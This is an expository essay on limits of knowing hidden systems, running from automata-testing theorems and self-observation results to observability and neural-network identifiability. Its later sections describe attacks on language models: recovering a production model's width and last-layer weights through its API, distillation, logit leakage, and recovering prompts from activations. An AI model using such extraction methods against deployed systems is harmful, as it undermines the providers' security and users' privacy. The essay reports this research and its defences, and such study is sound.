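Angluin also considered a learner that has no such teacher and instead checks its proposal on randomly chosen sequences. If the proposal were wrong on at least one sequence in a thousand, it would have less than a 1 per cent chance of passing 4,605 random checks. Passing is therefore good evidence that errors are rare among sequences chosen in the same way, but it doesn't rule out a lock. The proposal "It never opens" is true of all but one in about 10<sup>47</sup> sequences of ten symbols, so it would pass as many random checks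 as anyone could carry out.

### Fields's extension to the whole environment

All these results assume that the tester knows which machine she is testing. Fields questioned this assumption in his 2012 paper. He imagined an observer who wanders around a laboratory with only a Geiger counter to inform her. The counter typically reads 3 both at one metre from a certain cobalt source and at two metres from a caesium source with four times the activity. If someone exchanged the sources and their distances, her records would look the same. A second instrument that measured distance might distinguish these two cases, but Fields argued that some other cases would always remain indistinguishable.

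Fields later turned this into a theorem about everything around an observer. *Building the Observer into the System* (Fields, 2016) defines a black box as a system about which no observer can have more "non-hypothetical" information than a finite list of observed inputs and outputs contains. The list is finite because recording each yes-or-no answer takes energy, at least about 3 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules at body temperature, and no observer has an unlimited supply.

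Fields's no-boundary theorem states that if the observable world contains a black box, then the observable world is itself a black box. The proof supposes that the world contains a black box but is not one. Fields argues that the world must then contain something observable that is separable from the box, meaning that the box's states do not depend on it. But this would be a fact about the box's complete table, and by Moore's theorem no finite set of observations can establish such a fact. He concludes that the supposition contradicts itself. Engineers normally assume that a device they are testing isn't responding to their heartbeats or to the phases of the Moon, but Fields argues that they can't prove this by testing.

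The engineer cannot prove that the device is independent of the Moon, because he cannot rule out machine B. A device could behave like A for years and then respond to the next full moon. But the theorem claims more than this, and the proof does not support the extra claim. The device may be completely independent of the Moon even if nobody has the information to prove it, and this would not contradict the assumption that it is a black box. The proof also does not explain why a world that is not a black box would have to contain something separable from the box.

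Much of the rest follows from Fields's definition. Moore proved that finite tests could not identify a completely unknown machine. Fields defines his system as one about which nobody can have any "non-hypothetical" information beyond a finite list of test results, so it follows immediately that nobody can know its complete table. A tester who has been told that her box has at most 1,001 states can identify its behaviour, but Fields would count that limit as a hypothesis unless observation had established it, and by Moore's theorem observation of the box alone never could. He grants that a small box's observed table can in fact be complete, but on his account the observer would have no proof that it was.

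The substantive question is therefore whether real objects are black boxes in this strict sense. Fields points out that opening a laptop reveals sealed components, and that opening those reveals more parts whose insides are hidden. He also argues from physics in *Decompositional equivalence* (Fields, 2014). Physicists may draw the line between a system and its surroundings wherever they like without changing how the whole behaves, and he infers that an observer can learn nothing from her results about boundaries inside her environment. But moving the line does not change how strongly the parts affect one another, and experiments can provide evidence about that. Whether a person counts machine A's lamp as part of the box or part of the room, the switch controls the lamp, and she can collect evidence that the Moon does not.

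Fields accepts evidence of this kind. He allows that people can keep a working model of what is inside a box until an observation refutes it, and he says that Moore's theorem rules out only certainty. An engineer rarely meets a completely unknown machine. He may know who made it, what it cost and how much memory would fit inside the case. The memory limit alone may be enough to limit the number of states. This information comes from earlier observations of other things and could be wrong, but if knowledge does not require certainty, he can use it to identify the behaviour of some boxes by finite testing.

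## Why no observer fully knows a system that contains it

An engineer who tests a sealed bomb-sight is outside it, and Moore's theorem concerns what such a tester can infer about an unknown machine. If he wanted to know the state of the whole workshop, including himself and his notebook, he would face a different limit, one that applies even to someone who has the complete table of rules.

### Counting records

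A bit has two possible states, so a memory of m bits has 2<sup>m</sup> possible states and can hold at most 2<sup>m</sup> different records. If an observer is only a three-bit memory, and its world contains only that memory and one lamp, then the memory has 8 states and the world has 16, because each memory state can occur with the lamp on or off. There are only 8 records for 16 states, so at least two states of the world must share a record, and an observer with that record cannot tell which of them the world is in.

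Extra memory doesn't help, because the memory is part of the world. A fourth bit gives the observer 16 possible records, but the world then has 32 possible states. If everything outside an m-bit memory has r possible states, the world has r × 2<sup>m</sup>, which is more than the 2<sup>m</sup> possible records whenever r is at least 2.

The observer may include parts outside its memory, since something has to write and read the records. If those parts can vary while the memory stays the same, the memory cannot record the observer's full state either. This supports Heylighen's remark that no system can represent itself completely. The exception is a system that consists only of memory. It has exactly as many states as records, so each state trivially records itself.

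By the same count, an observer can record everything about a smaller thing. Two bits are enough for the three positions of Turing's wheel, and ten bits give 1,024 records, enough for the 1,001 states of machine B. Recording the mechanism takes more room, at least for an observer who begins with no idea which machine is in the box. For a box with one button, one lamp and 1,001 states, there are 1,001<sup>1,001</sup> × 2<sup>1,001</sup> possible tables, and a separate record for each takes nearly 11,000 bits, about as much as half a page of printed text. An observer who runs out of room can add more memory, which enlarges the world that contains the observer but not the box.

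One observer may be able to record every state of another, but two observers cannot do this to each other if their memories are finite and each has working parts besides its memory. Suppose Alice's memory can record every state of Bob. It must then have at least as many states as the whole of Bob, and so more than Bob's memory alone. If Bob's memory could also record every state of Alice, it would have more states than Alice's memory by the same reasoning. Each memory would then have more states than the other, which is impossible.

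### Breuer's theorem about present states

The counting argument assumes that every combination of states can occur. Suppose the observer is a single bit that copies the lamp. Together they have four combinations of states, but after a successful copy they are either both on or both off. The bit's own state shows which, so the observer has a complete record of its world, but only because something rules out the two combinations in which copying fails. If copying could fail, the bit might be on while the lamp is off, and the bit's state would not reveal the mistake.

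Breuer (1995) proved in *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements* that no observer can distinguish all the present states of a system that contains the observer. The result holds for both classical and quantum systems, whether they change deterministically or partly at random.

We can prove a simple version from two assumptions.

1. Whatever an observer has recorded at a given moment is part of the observer's own state at that moment.
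2. The system contains more than the observer, in the sense that at least two of its possible states differ only outside the observer.

If two states of the system differ only outside the observer, the observer is in the same state in both. By the first assumption, it then has the same records in both, so it cannot tell from those records which state the system is in.

This proof does not depend on how the system reached its present state or what it will do next, so random events do not affect it. It also does not rely on counting, so it covers an imaginary observer with infinite memory, to which the counting argument does not apply. Such an observer could shift every bit in its memory by one place and write the lamp's state in the gap. Its memory would then hold a complete record of the world a moment earlier, including its own previous contents. The observer still could not tell from its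 memory whether the lamp had changed since.

In quantum physics, a whole can have two different states even though each part taken alone looks the same in both, because the states differ in how the parts are correlated. Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen made such correlations famous in 1935. Breuer concluded that an observer cannot measure correlations of this kind between itself and an outside system.

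The theorem shows only that there is at least one pair of states the observer cannot tell apart, so the observer may still know almost everything about the system. In the world of the three-bit memory, the missing information could be just the state of the lamp. A person in a workshop is missing far more, since the workshop includes every cell of her body, but she may still know where all the tools are.

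### Aerts's diagonal argument

An observer that correctly copies a lamp's state may have no record of whether the copy is correct. Aerts (2005), in *Undecidable classical properties of observers*, argued that no observer can fully remove this kind of doubt about itself.

In Aerts's model, an observation ends in "yes" or "no", and the outcome depends on the states of both the observer and the thing observed. An observer's state is perfect for testing a property if it leads to the right answer whatever state the observed thing is in. This is a reasonable standard for someone reading a clock, because she can put on her glasses and switch on the light first. But if she is observing herself, the states she has to be right about include those in which her glasses are off and the room is dark. Aerts points out that an observer examining itself loses the freedom to get into a suitable state first.

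A simplified version shows how the contradiction arises. A state of the observer is negative if the observer, when using that state to examine the state itself, answers "no". Suppose one state, m, is perfect for testing whether states are negative, and the observer uses m to examine m. If the observer answers "no", then m is negative, so the answer should have been "yes". If the observer answers "yes", then m isn't negative, so the answer should have been "no". Both answers are wrong, so no state can be perfect for this test. Mathematicians call this a diagonal argument because, in a table of the answers the observer gives when using each state to examine every state, the answers about the state being used lie on the diagonal.

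Aerts applied similar reasoning to the property of being a perfect observer. He assumed that for every state suited to testing a property there is another that reverses "yes" and "no", so that the observer can also test for the property's absence. An observer that examined itself in the reversed state would have to report that it was not a perfect observer. That report would be correct, which would make the observer perfect, so it should have reported the opposite. Aerts concluded that no observer can perfectly observe certain properties of itself. He identifies a thing's state with the collection of properties it has in that state, so no observer can perfectly observe its own state.

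An instrument that reads itself correctly in every state except one is not a perfect observer by this standard. Aerts accepts that real observers can observe many properties perfectly with a high probability of success, and that a second observer could check the first. He adds that the second would then face the same problem about itself, and so would a third. This regress is a problem for anyone who requires every observer to be checked, but it doesn't stop a watchmaker from learning about a watch after a colleague has checked his eyesight.

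### A question that every device gets wrong

*Physical limits of inference* (Wolpert, 2007) defines an inference device broadly enough to cover prediction, observation and memory. The definition starts from the set U of all possible histories of the universe, each running from beginning to end. An inference device is a pair of functions on U. The setup function X gives how the device is prepared in each history, including the question it must answer. The conclusion function Y gives the device's final answer, "yes" or "no", and each answer occurs in at least one history.

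Let Γ be a quantity that depends on the history, such as whether the sky is clear at noon. The device infers Γ if, for every value γ that Γ can take, some setup x guarantees a correct answer to the question "Is Γ equal to γ?" This means that in every history where X = x, the device concludes "yes" if Γ = γ and "no" otherwise.

*Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (Wolpert, 2017) illustrates the definition with a table of three possible histories. Here is the table with the weather filled in.

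| History | Setup | Conclusion | Sky at noon |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | "Will it be clear?" | yes | clear |
| b | "Will it be cloudy?" | no | clear |
| c | "Will it be clear?" | no | cloudy |

The first setup occurs in histories a and c, and the second only in history b. The conclusion is right in all three, so the device infers the state of the sky. It gets the second question right easily, though, because in this small universe nobody ever asks "Will it be cloudy?" before a cloudy noon.

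Wolpert proved that for every device there is some yes-or-no quantity it does not infer. One such quantity is the device's own conclusion. The correct answer to "Is the device's conclusion 'no'?" is always the opposite of what the device concludes, so no setup can make the device answer it correctly.

A predictor can be unable to answer a question correctly even if the question does not mention the predictor. Suppose a predictor is wired to a lamp, which lights a minute after the predictor answers "yes" and stays dark after it answers "no". Someone asks whether the lamp will be dark. Answering "yes" lights the lamp and answering "no" leaves it dark, so the predictor is wrong either way. A faster computer would make no difference. Writing the right answer into the predictor's program would not help either. If the program contained the fact that the lamp will stay dark, the predictor would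 still have to answer "no", which is wrong, for that fact to be true. Yet a neighbour who watches through the window and knows how the predictor works could predict the lamp correctly every time.

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew every force and position in nature at one moment, and for which the future would be as certain as the past. Wolpert concluded that even a deterministic universe could not contain an intellect able to answer every question about that universe's future. Adding a second intellect to answer the questions the first cannot would not solve the problem, because the two together would form a device with its own conclusion, subject to the same limit. The theorem does not apply to an intellect outside the universe.

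Although no device can infer every quantity, Wolpert also shows that for any given quantity, some device can infer it, provided there are at least three possible histories.

The second result is weaker than it sounds. When the quantity has three or more values, Wolpert's proof gives every history its own setup and has the device conclude "yes" in exactly one history. If the sky is clear in that history, its setup gives a correct "yes" to "Is it clear?" For "Is it snowing?" Wolpert chooses a setup that occurs only in a history without snow, so the device's "no" must be right. A forecaster could get a perfect record on snow the same way, by answering questions about it only in July. The result shows that no quantity is impossible to infer under the definition, but it gives no reason to think that anyone could build a useful device for inferring one.

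This weakness of the definition makes the negative theorem stronger, because there is a question on which a device cannot get credit even though right answers count when they are accidental.

### MacKay on predicting a choice

In 1960 the British brain scientist Donald MacKay made a related argument about people in *On the Logical Indeterminacy of a Free Choice*. Suppose a scientist calculates from the state of a woman's brain that she will choose tea. If he tells her and she believes him, her brain is no longer in the state he used for the calculation, so his prediction may no longer hold. MacKay argued that even if brains were fully deterministic, no one could give her a prediction that she would be obliged to accept as true before she chose.

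Wolpert complained that this earlier work was informal and dealt only with prediction. He also rejected MacKay's claim that a prediction about a person's future cannot account for how learning it will affect that person. Engineers have methods for this kind of problem. Adaptive controllers revise their models of a system while acting on it, and Bellman's equations let a planner choose an action now while accounting for how he will respond to later information.

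The criticism is fair for some people and some predictions. If the woman tends to do as others expect, the scientist can allow for this, and "You will choose tea" may be correct partly because she heard it. But if she always does the opposite of what she hears, no prediction he tells her can be correct, just like with the lamp on the end of the wire. Even when a prediction succeeds, if it would come true only because she believed it, she would not be wrong to doubt it, since her doubt would make it false. Wolpert's own theorem therefore supports a version of MacKay's conclusion, although it doesn't support the claim he criticised.

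### When two devices infer each other

A neighbour at the window can predict the lamp that defeats the predictor, but two observers cannot always predict each other. Wolpert calls two devices distinguishable if every setup of one can occur together with every setup of the other, so that preparing one never restricts how someone can prepare the other. He proved that two distinguishable devices cannot both infer each other's conclusions.

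Suppose a referee hands Alice and Bob one card each, printed with either "Is the other person's answer yes?" or "Is the other person's answer no?" If Alice gets a "yes" card and Bob gets a "no" card, Alice is right exactly when their answers agree and Bob is right exactly when they differ, so one of them must be wrong. If they could infer each other, each could prepare for either card in a way that guaranteed a correct answer. Distinguishability means that Alice's preparation for "yes" can occur together with Bob's for "no", so both guarantees cannot hold.

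The condition matters because only the mixed deal prevents both players from being right. If the referee always gives them the same kind of card, they can both always be right by agreeing on "yes" cards and differing on "no" cards. The theorem also leaves open that Bob may be able to infer all of Alice's answers, provided she cannot infer all of his. Wolpert showed in 2017 that Alice must then fail on at least three different yes-or-no quantities, unless the two conclusions are always the same or always opposite.

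A related theorem applies whether or not the devices are distinguishable, but it concerns a stronger kind of inference. One device strongly infers another if it can force any setup of the other to occur and still answer correctly about the resulting conclusion. No two devices can strongly infer each other, so a universe can contain at most one device that strongly infers all the rest. Wolpert half-jokingly suggested calling this and his related results the "monotheism theorem".

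All of these theorems concern guaranteed correctness. Wolpert's 2017 paper mainly extends inference devices into a theory of knowledge in which someone can know some facts without knowing everything that follows from them. It also proves that two distinguishable devices can infer each other almost perfectly if correctness need not be guaranteed. His example works if the referee rarely deals the two players different cards. Suppose that in 100 rounds, both players get "yes" cards 94 times and both get "no" cards twice. Only Alice gets a "yes" card in two rounds, and only Bob gets one in the other two. The players' answers agree when both have "yes" cards and differ in every other round. A player with a "no" card is then always right, and a player with a "yes" card is right in 94 rounds out of 96. On Wolpert's scale, where 1 means always right and 0 means no better than a coin toss, each player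 scores about 0.98. The referee can bring both scores as close to 1 as he likes by dealing different cards even less often.

This depends on how the referee chooses the cards. If he chooses each player's card by a separate toss of a fair coin, the product of the two scores cannot exceed 1/4. With the same rule for answering, each player would always be right about "no" cards but right only half the time about "yes" cards, which gives each a score of 1/2. So two observers can each know a good deal about what the other will conclude if each has a good idea of what the other is trying to find out. The theorems also don't stop them from knowing other facts about each other, such as their ages or what is in their pockets.

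### An observer and a separate, smaller thing

These results rule out complete knowledge of a system that includes the observer, and they limit what two observers can know about each other. They do not by themselves prevent an observer from knowing the full state and mechanism of a smaller, separate system.

An engineer whose box holds machine A, the one with a single switch that flips at every press, needs one bit to record the switch's position and four more to record which of the 16 possible two-state tables is correct. He is outside the box, and the box does not respond to what he writes, so none of the proofs rules out his knowing the machine fully. An outside observer still needs enough memory. Ten bits would be too few to record the full state of the Manchester computer, which had about 165,000 bits, but seven or eight pages of print would hold it.

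Now suppose someone links the box to the notebook. A camera reads the engineer's prediction of whether the lamp will be on, and a lever then presses the button or leaves it alone, whichever makes the prediction wrong. The engineer can no longer write down a correct prediction, as Wolpert's theorem implies. He still knows the position of the switch and what a press would do, but he cannot correctly state the next input in advance, because it now depends on his prediction. His failure to predict the lamp therefore does not show that he is ignorant of anything inside the box.

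## The case that hidden states can be recovered

An engineer outside a small machine isn't subject to the limits on self-knowledge, but she still has to infer the machine's state from the few effects she can observe. Engineers routinely solve such problems. For example, no sensor measures the chemicals inside a phone's battery, but the phone's software can estimate the remaining charge from the current and voltage at the terminals.

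In 1960 the engineer Rudolf Kalman introduced a theory of when a system's hidden state can be inferred. Engineers call a system observable if someone who knows its rules can work out its internal state from its inputs and outputs over a finite time. Defenders of this view can accept that an observer sees only a state's effects and still argue that a series of effects often fits only one state.

### A train on a straight track

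Suppose a train runs along a straight track at constant speed. Its state consists of two numbers, position and velocity. Every second the position increases by the velocity.

An observer beside the track sees the front of a train at the 100-metre mark and, one second later, at the 120-metre mark. She has observed only positions, but she now knows that the train's velocity is 20 metres per second and can predict its position at any later moment. The first reading alone was consistent with any velocity. As the clock stories show, a single effect can have many possible causes, but a sequence of two effects may have only one.

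A passenger in a windowless train carriage can see only a speedometer, which reads a steady 20 for an hour. A train one kilometre further along at the same speed would give the same readings, so she can never learn her position from them. If someone tells her where the journey began, she can work out her position by adding up the distance travelled, but the starting point didn't come from the speedometer.

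Kalman's test counts how many of the readings are independent. With starting position p and velocity v, the position readings are p, p + v, p + 2v and so on. The coefficients of p and v form the rows (1, 0), (1, 1), (1, 2) and so on. The rank of a set of rows is the largest number of them that are independent, meaning that none is a sum of multiples of the others. The first two rows are independent, but the third is twice the second minus the first, so the rank is 2, the same as the number of unknowns. Every speedometer reading gives the row (0, 1), so the rank stays at 1 however many readings the passenger takes.

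The same count works for any linear system, in which each number in the next state, and each output, is a sum of fixed multiples of the numbers in the present state and the input. If a table of multiples A leads from one state to the next and a row C gives the output, the rows to examine are C, CA, CA<sup>2</sup> and so on up to CA<sup>n−1</sup>, where n is how many numbers the state contains. The system is observable exactly when their rank is n. Every later row is a sum of multiples of these, so if n readings do not settle the state, more readings of the same kind will not either. (A tester who knows the maximum number of states in a closed box can stop after a finite test for a similar reason.)

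Linear systems also don't have the problem that machine D had, where pressing either button destroyed the information the other would have revealed. A known input to a linear system adds the same amount to the readings whatever the state is, so an observer can subtract it. If the driver speeds up by a known amount, the observer beside the track can still work out where the train started and how fast it was going.

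She cannot tell from the rank how accurate her answer will be. If each position reading may be wrong by a metre, two readings a second apart could give a velocity that is wrong by 2 metres per second. Taking the readings 100 seconds apart reduces the possible error to 0.02 metres per second, but only if the train kept a constant speed throughout.

### Choosing what to measure in a large network

A living cell contains hundreds or thousands of kinds of molecule whose concentrations affect one another, and biologists can measure only some of them. Liu, Slotine and Barabási (2013), in *Observability of complex systems*, asked which measurements are enough to determine the rest. Testing every set of sensors is impractical for a large system, because N variables give about 2<sup>N</sup> sets and even one rank test may take too long.

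Liu and colleagues instead drew a diagram with an arrow from one variable to another whenever the second appears in the equation for the first one's rate of change. For the train, an arrow runs from position to velocity, because velocity is the rate at which position changes, and no arrow runs back. Watching a variable can reveal only what lies further along the arrows, so the position needs its own sensor. In larger diagrams, some variables form groups in which each member can be reached from any other by following the arrows. Liu and colleagues proved that if no arrow enters such a group from outside, an observer must watch at least one of its members to recover the full state, whatever the equations are.

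This rule gives the fewest sensors that could work, but they may not be enough. To check, the researchers generated 1,000 random systems of chemical reactions and applied a rank test to each. The sensors were enough in every system whose reactions were all connected. In a simplified model of how cells break down sugar, with ten substances, the concentration of pyruvate, an end product, was enough to recover the other nine. For the known metabolism of the bacterium *E. coli*, the rule gave a minimum of 96 sensors for 1,668 substances, and for human metabolism, 293 for 2,763. Those networks were too large for the rank test, so the evidence that so few sensors would be enough comes from the smaller cases.

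The diagram fails when a system has a hidden symmetry. Suppose an observer can see a total that grows each second by b times c, where b and c are hidden and constant. Arrows lead from the total to both, so according to the diagram, a sensor on the total should be enough. But if the total grows by 12 each second, b and c might be 2 and 6, or 3 and 4, and the observer cannot tell which, however long they watch. Liu and colleagues gave a slightly larger example of this. They found such symmetries extremely rare in reaction networks, but in linear networks the diagram generally underestimates the number of sensors needed.

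A more practical objection is that small errors in the readings can produce large errors in the inferred state. Imagine a chain of ten quantities in which each one is the rate of change of the one before it, and the tenth is constant. A sensor on the first is enough to pass the rank test. To find the tenth from readings a tenth of a second apart, the observer must take differences between successive readings, then differences of those differences, and so on, nine times in all, and divide the result by 0.1<sup>9</sup>. If each reading may be wrong by a millionth of a unit, the answer may be wrong by 512,000 units. Readings a second apart would reduce the possible error to about 0.0005, but the system would have to follow its equations undisturbed for nine seconds, which may be unrealistic for a cell.

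The same three researchers expected noise to increase the number of sensors needed. *Spectrum of controlling and observing complex networks* (Yan, Tsekenis and colleagues, 2015), a later paper they wrote with others, still described the resulting uncertainty as a significant challenge. Drawing the diagram also requires only a list of reactions, while computing the hidden concentrations requires their speeds as well. In the news article *Through a sensor, clearly* (2013), Liu said that without a system's parameters "we can never design a real observer" that reconstructs its whole state.

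He and his colleagues suggested treating an unknown parameter as another hidden variable that never changes. Finding the speed of a reaction then becomes an observability problem. The same idea applies to the weights of a trained neural network, because they are also constants that an outsider does not know.

### Changes to the weights that no output reveals

Recovering a network's weights from its inputs and outputs would mean recovering its mechanism. No one can recover the weights completely this way, because some changes to them leave every output the same.

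In a network with one hidden layer, meaning a layer between the input and the output, each hidden unit applies a fixed function to a weighted sum plus a constant, called a bias. It then multiplies the result by an outgoing weight. Swapping two hidden units, along with their weights and biases, doesn't change the network's output. If the fixed function replaces negative values with zero, multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weight by the same number also leaves the output unchanged. For example, 3·max(0, 2x) = 2·max(0, 3x), since both sides are 6x when x is positive and 0 otherwise. This is the same symmetry as with b and c, where only the product mattered.

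Other networks use tanh, an S-shaped function that levels off at −1 and 1. Changing the scale of a tanh unit does affect the output, but reversing the signs of all its weights and its bias does not, because tanh(−t) = −tanh(t). A layer of ten such units has about 3.7 billion equivalent versions, because the units can be arranged in 3,628,800 orders and their signs can be chosen in 1,024 ways.

In 1992 the mathematician Héctor Sussmann proved that if a network with one hidden layer of tanh units and a single output has no redundant units, any network of the same kind and size that computes the same function can differ from it only in the order of its hidden units and in sign flips that cancel out. *Consistent feature selection for neural networks via Adaptive Group Lasso* (2020) states the condition precisely as the requirement that no network with fewer hidden units has the same outputs for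 every input. Two hidden units with the same incoming weights and bias would violate this condition, because one unit could replace both.

Complex numbers help to explain why the theorem is true. Vlačić and Bölcskei (2020), in *Affine Symmetries and Neural Network Identifiability*, show that each tanh unit leaves a trace in the function the network computes. The formula for tanh accepts complex numbers, which combine an ordinary number with a multiple of the square root of −1, and near some of these its value grows without limit. For the unit tanh(2t + 1), these points lie π/2 apart on a vertical line at −1/2. The spacing gives the size of the weight, 2, and the position of the line then gives the bias, 1, though both signs might be reversed. Different units leave different sets of points, although sets that overlap are harder to separate.

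In 1994 Charles Fefferman used this idea to prove a similar theorem for networks with many layers. He required every unit to connect to every unit in the next layer, the biases within each layer to be distinct and nonzero, and the ratios between certain weights to avoid a long list of simple fractions. Many real networks break these rules because they have missing connections or biases of zero. Vlačić and Bölcskei removed these requirements for tanh networks and kept only the condition that no unit is redundant. For units that replace negative values with zero, they found networks that always output zero even though no simple symmetry can shrink them. Attaching one of these to another network changes that network's structure but not its outputs, so networks with this type of unit have more equivalent versions than reordering and rescaling can explain.

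All these theorems assume that the observer knows the exact output for every possible input, and none provides a method for finding the weights. A language model can receive only sequences of tokens (words or word fragments) from a fixed vocabulary, up to some maximum length, so even a complete record of its outputs would cover only a finite number of inputs. Vlačić and Bölcskei point out that knowing a function on fewer inputs can only increase the number of networks that fit it.

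### The width of a language model's last layer

One part of a language model leaves a simple trace in its outputs. Just before choosing a token, the model reduces the text so far to a list of numbers, whose length is called the model's width. Its last layer scores every token in the vocabulary by taking a weighted sum of these numbers, and a formula converts the scores into probabilities. The vocabulary usually has tens of thousands of tokens, while the width is typically a few thousand.

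Suppose a tiny model has a width of 2 and a vocabulary of five words. Its weights might turn the two hidden numbers, a and b, into the scores a, b, a + b, a − b and 2a. One prompt gives a = 1 and b = 3, so the scores are 1, 3, 4, −2 and 2. Another gives a = 2 and b = 1, so the scores are 2, 1, 3, 1 and 4. The five scores for any third prompt will be a sum of multiples of these two lists. An outsider who knows nothing about a, b or the weights can notice this and conclude that the width is 2.

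Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) showed in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* that the rank of a large collection of score lists cannot exceed the model's width. It equals the width if the hidden numbers and the last layer's weights both vary in every available direction. They found a width of 1,024 for OpenAI's model ada and 2,048 for babbage, and OpenAI confirmed both figures. They also found the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI asked them not to publish. When they tried the method on GPT-2 Small, a public model whose width is 768, they got 757 because the model effectively used only that many dimensions.

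Carlini and colleagues also recovered the last layer's weights in ada and babbage for less than $20, but only up to an unknown mixing of the hidden numbers. In the tiny model, the hidden numbers might have been a + b and a − b instead of a and b, with different weights that gave the same scores. In general, if W is the table of weights and g is the list of hidden numbers, then Wg = (WG)(G<sup>−1</sup>g) for any invertible table G. The researchers saw no obvious way to extend the method beyond the last layer. OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces after learning of the work.

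### Later recoveries and their limits

Many companies still return token scores, though usually only a few for each token. *Differentiation-Based Extraction of Proprietary Data from Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2025) reports that 8 of 14 major vendors returned them in practice. According to a survey of interfaces in *Echoes within the Reasoning* (2026), OpenAI and DeepSeek show at most 20 alternatives for each token, and Alibaba shows at most 5 for its Qwen models. A matrix built from lists of 20 scores has a rank of at most 20, so these lists alone would not reveal a hidden width in the thousands.

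Twenty scores can also leave much of a single prediction unknown. Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access*, derived a formula for how much. If an interface shows the K highest scores from a vocabulary of V tokens, and the hidden scores are all at most τ, two sets of probabilities that fit the same display can differ by as much as

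(V − K)e<sup>τ</sup> / (Z + (V − K)e<sup>τ</sup>),

where Z is the sum of e<sup>score</sup> over the tokens shown. With 50,000 tokens, 20 of them shown, and e<sup>τ</sup> equal to a hundred-thousandth of Z, the hidden tokens could together have any probability from zero to about one third. An interface that shows probabilities instead of scores gives away this total, but not how the hidden tokens share it.

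Limiting the scores does not stop someone from copying a model's abilities. Nie and colleagues trained a second model to imitate a Qwen model that was good at mathematics. Training on the highest scores alone transferred 12 per cent of the Qwen model's special ability, training on all the scores transferred 56 per cent, and training on its written answers transferred 96 per cent. The copy trained on all the scores had closed 99 per cent of the gap between the two models' probabilities, so closely matching a model's predictions does not guarantee closely matching its ability.

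With more data, the outputs can reveal more about the last layer. Just before that layer, nearly all current language models rescale the vector of hidden numbers to a standard length, which places it on a high-dimensional sphere. The last layer stretches this sphere into an ellipsoid. In *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025) recovered the ellipsoid of a model with a million parameters and a width of 64, and accurately estimated the layer's stretching and rotation. They judged the method infeasible for commercial models. Its computing time grows with the sixth power of the width, so a model with a width of 4,096 would take roughly 69 billion times as long.

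The probabilities also leave one constant undetermined, because adding the same number to every score doesn't change them. With exact arithmetic, an outsider could never learn this constant, but Chen and Gong (2026) found in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* that rounding in real computers can leak it, and they demonstrated this on 11 public models.

The weights below a model's last layer may be impossible to recover, however much data or computing an observer has. Khilar (2026), in *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*, built a toy model with a width of 64 and looked for changes to an inner layer that left every output the same to within rounding error. Of the 2,048 numbers needed to specify one table of weights in that layer, 1,792 could take any value. Adding a pair of units that cancelled each other out also left the outputs unchanged. The proportion of free numbers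 is so high because Khilar's inputs varied in only 8 of the 64 directions, so weights that act only on the other 56 had no effect. That proportion is weak evidence about commercial models, because the text they process may vary in far more of their directions.

Khilar could tell from the toy model's outputs that it was passing about eight independent quantities through a curved inner layer, but could not tell what the weights were. The model's score lists filled 40 dimensions, but close up they varied in only 7 or 8. Similarly, a circle needs two dimensions to contain it, but a point on it can move only along the curve.

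### Recovering a prompt from a model's activations

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, a 2025 paper by Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, shows that someone who has a language model's weights, and the activations of one layer at every position in an input text, can recover that text exactly. The method does not recover the weights or work from the model's outputs.

Nikolaou and colleagues proved that standard language models are injective with probability 1, meaning that different texts always produce different final activations at the last token. They assumed random starting weights, smooth functions in the units and ordinary training. For any two texts, the combinations of weights that would produce identical activations form a set with no volume, like a curve drawn on a sheet of paper. Random starting weights have zero probability of falling in that set, and they showed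 that training has zero probability of moving a model into it. An engineer could still build an exception deliberately, for example by giving two tokens identical starting numbers.

To test this, they compared 100,000 texts in about 5 billion pairs and found no two with the same final activations in any of the models. They then tried to recover 100 prompts from GPT-2 Small, each 20 tokens long, including ten random strings of tokens. They recovered all 100 without error, taking 28 seconds per prompt on average.

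The recovery is quick because the activations at a given position depend only on the text up to that position, so the method can find one token at a time, in order. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a 20-token prompt takes at most a million trials, whereas there are about 10<sup>94</sup> possible prompts of that length. The theorem implies that the activations at the last position alone would identify the whole text, but Nikolaou and colleagues have no efficient method for recovering the text from those activations alone.

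The claim that different texts always produce different activations at the last position cannot be literally true of long texts on a real computer. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the models tested, has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens and a width of 4,096. At 16 bits per activation, the list of activations at the last position takes up 65,536 bits. A token needs about 17 bits, so there are more texts of 4,000 tokens than possible lists, and some texts must share one. The theorem avoids this problem because it treats activations as exact real numbers. A sample of 100,000 texts would be very unlikely to contain such a pair. The recovery method is not subject to this limit, since it uses a separate list for every token.

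*Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) adds the qualification that a model is not invertible if a researcher may feed in any numbers, rather than only those that represent real tokens, because many different inputs then give the same result. Similarly, we can recover a number from its square only if we know its sign, as we do when only positive numbers are allowed.

Within these limits, the result is strong because it means a language model's activations contain a full record of the text it has read. Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that a company that stores activations should protect them as it would the text itself.

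### What the observer has to know first

Everyone who recovered something in these cases already knew the class of system. The observer beside the track assumed a constant speed, and Liu and colleagues had the list of reactions. A critic could say that outsiders lack exactly this knowledge.

Data beyond the minimum can test the assumption, which partly answers the critic. If the train reaches the 140-metre mark after two seconds, a constant speed looks right, and if it reaches 143, something is wrong. Carlini and colleagues had a similar check, because the scores of an arbitrary system would not have a rank far below the size of the vocabulary. But such checks can be deliberately defeated. As a defence, they suggested adding false dimensions to the last layer, and showed how this could make GPT-2 Small look 1,024 wide instead of 768, so that an outsider would get a clear result with the wrong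 width.

The recoveries also needed enough precise data, though some needed less precision than others. Khilar still recovered the toy model's exact width, 64, after adding noise about as large as the scores, but the error in the last layer's recovered weights grew in proportion to the noise.

Finally, recovering the weights in these studies meant finding any one of a family of equivalent versions. Any version is enough to predict or copy the network, because they all give the same outputs. But this does not reveal which version is on the company's computers, and further queries will not help if the interface returns only exact outputs.

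## The view that nothing is hidden beyond the pattern of behaviour

All equivalent versions of a network are equally good for predicting what it will do. Some philosophers take a similar view of minds. They hold that if an observer knew everything a person does and would do in other circumstances, there would be nothing left to learn about what the person thinks or wants. This would be true even if the observer knew nothing about neurons, because on this view a belief is not something hidden among them.

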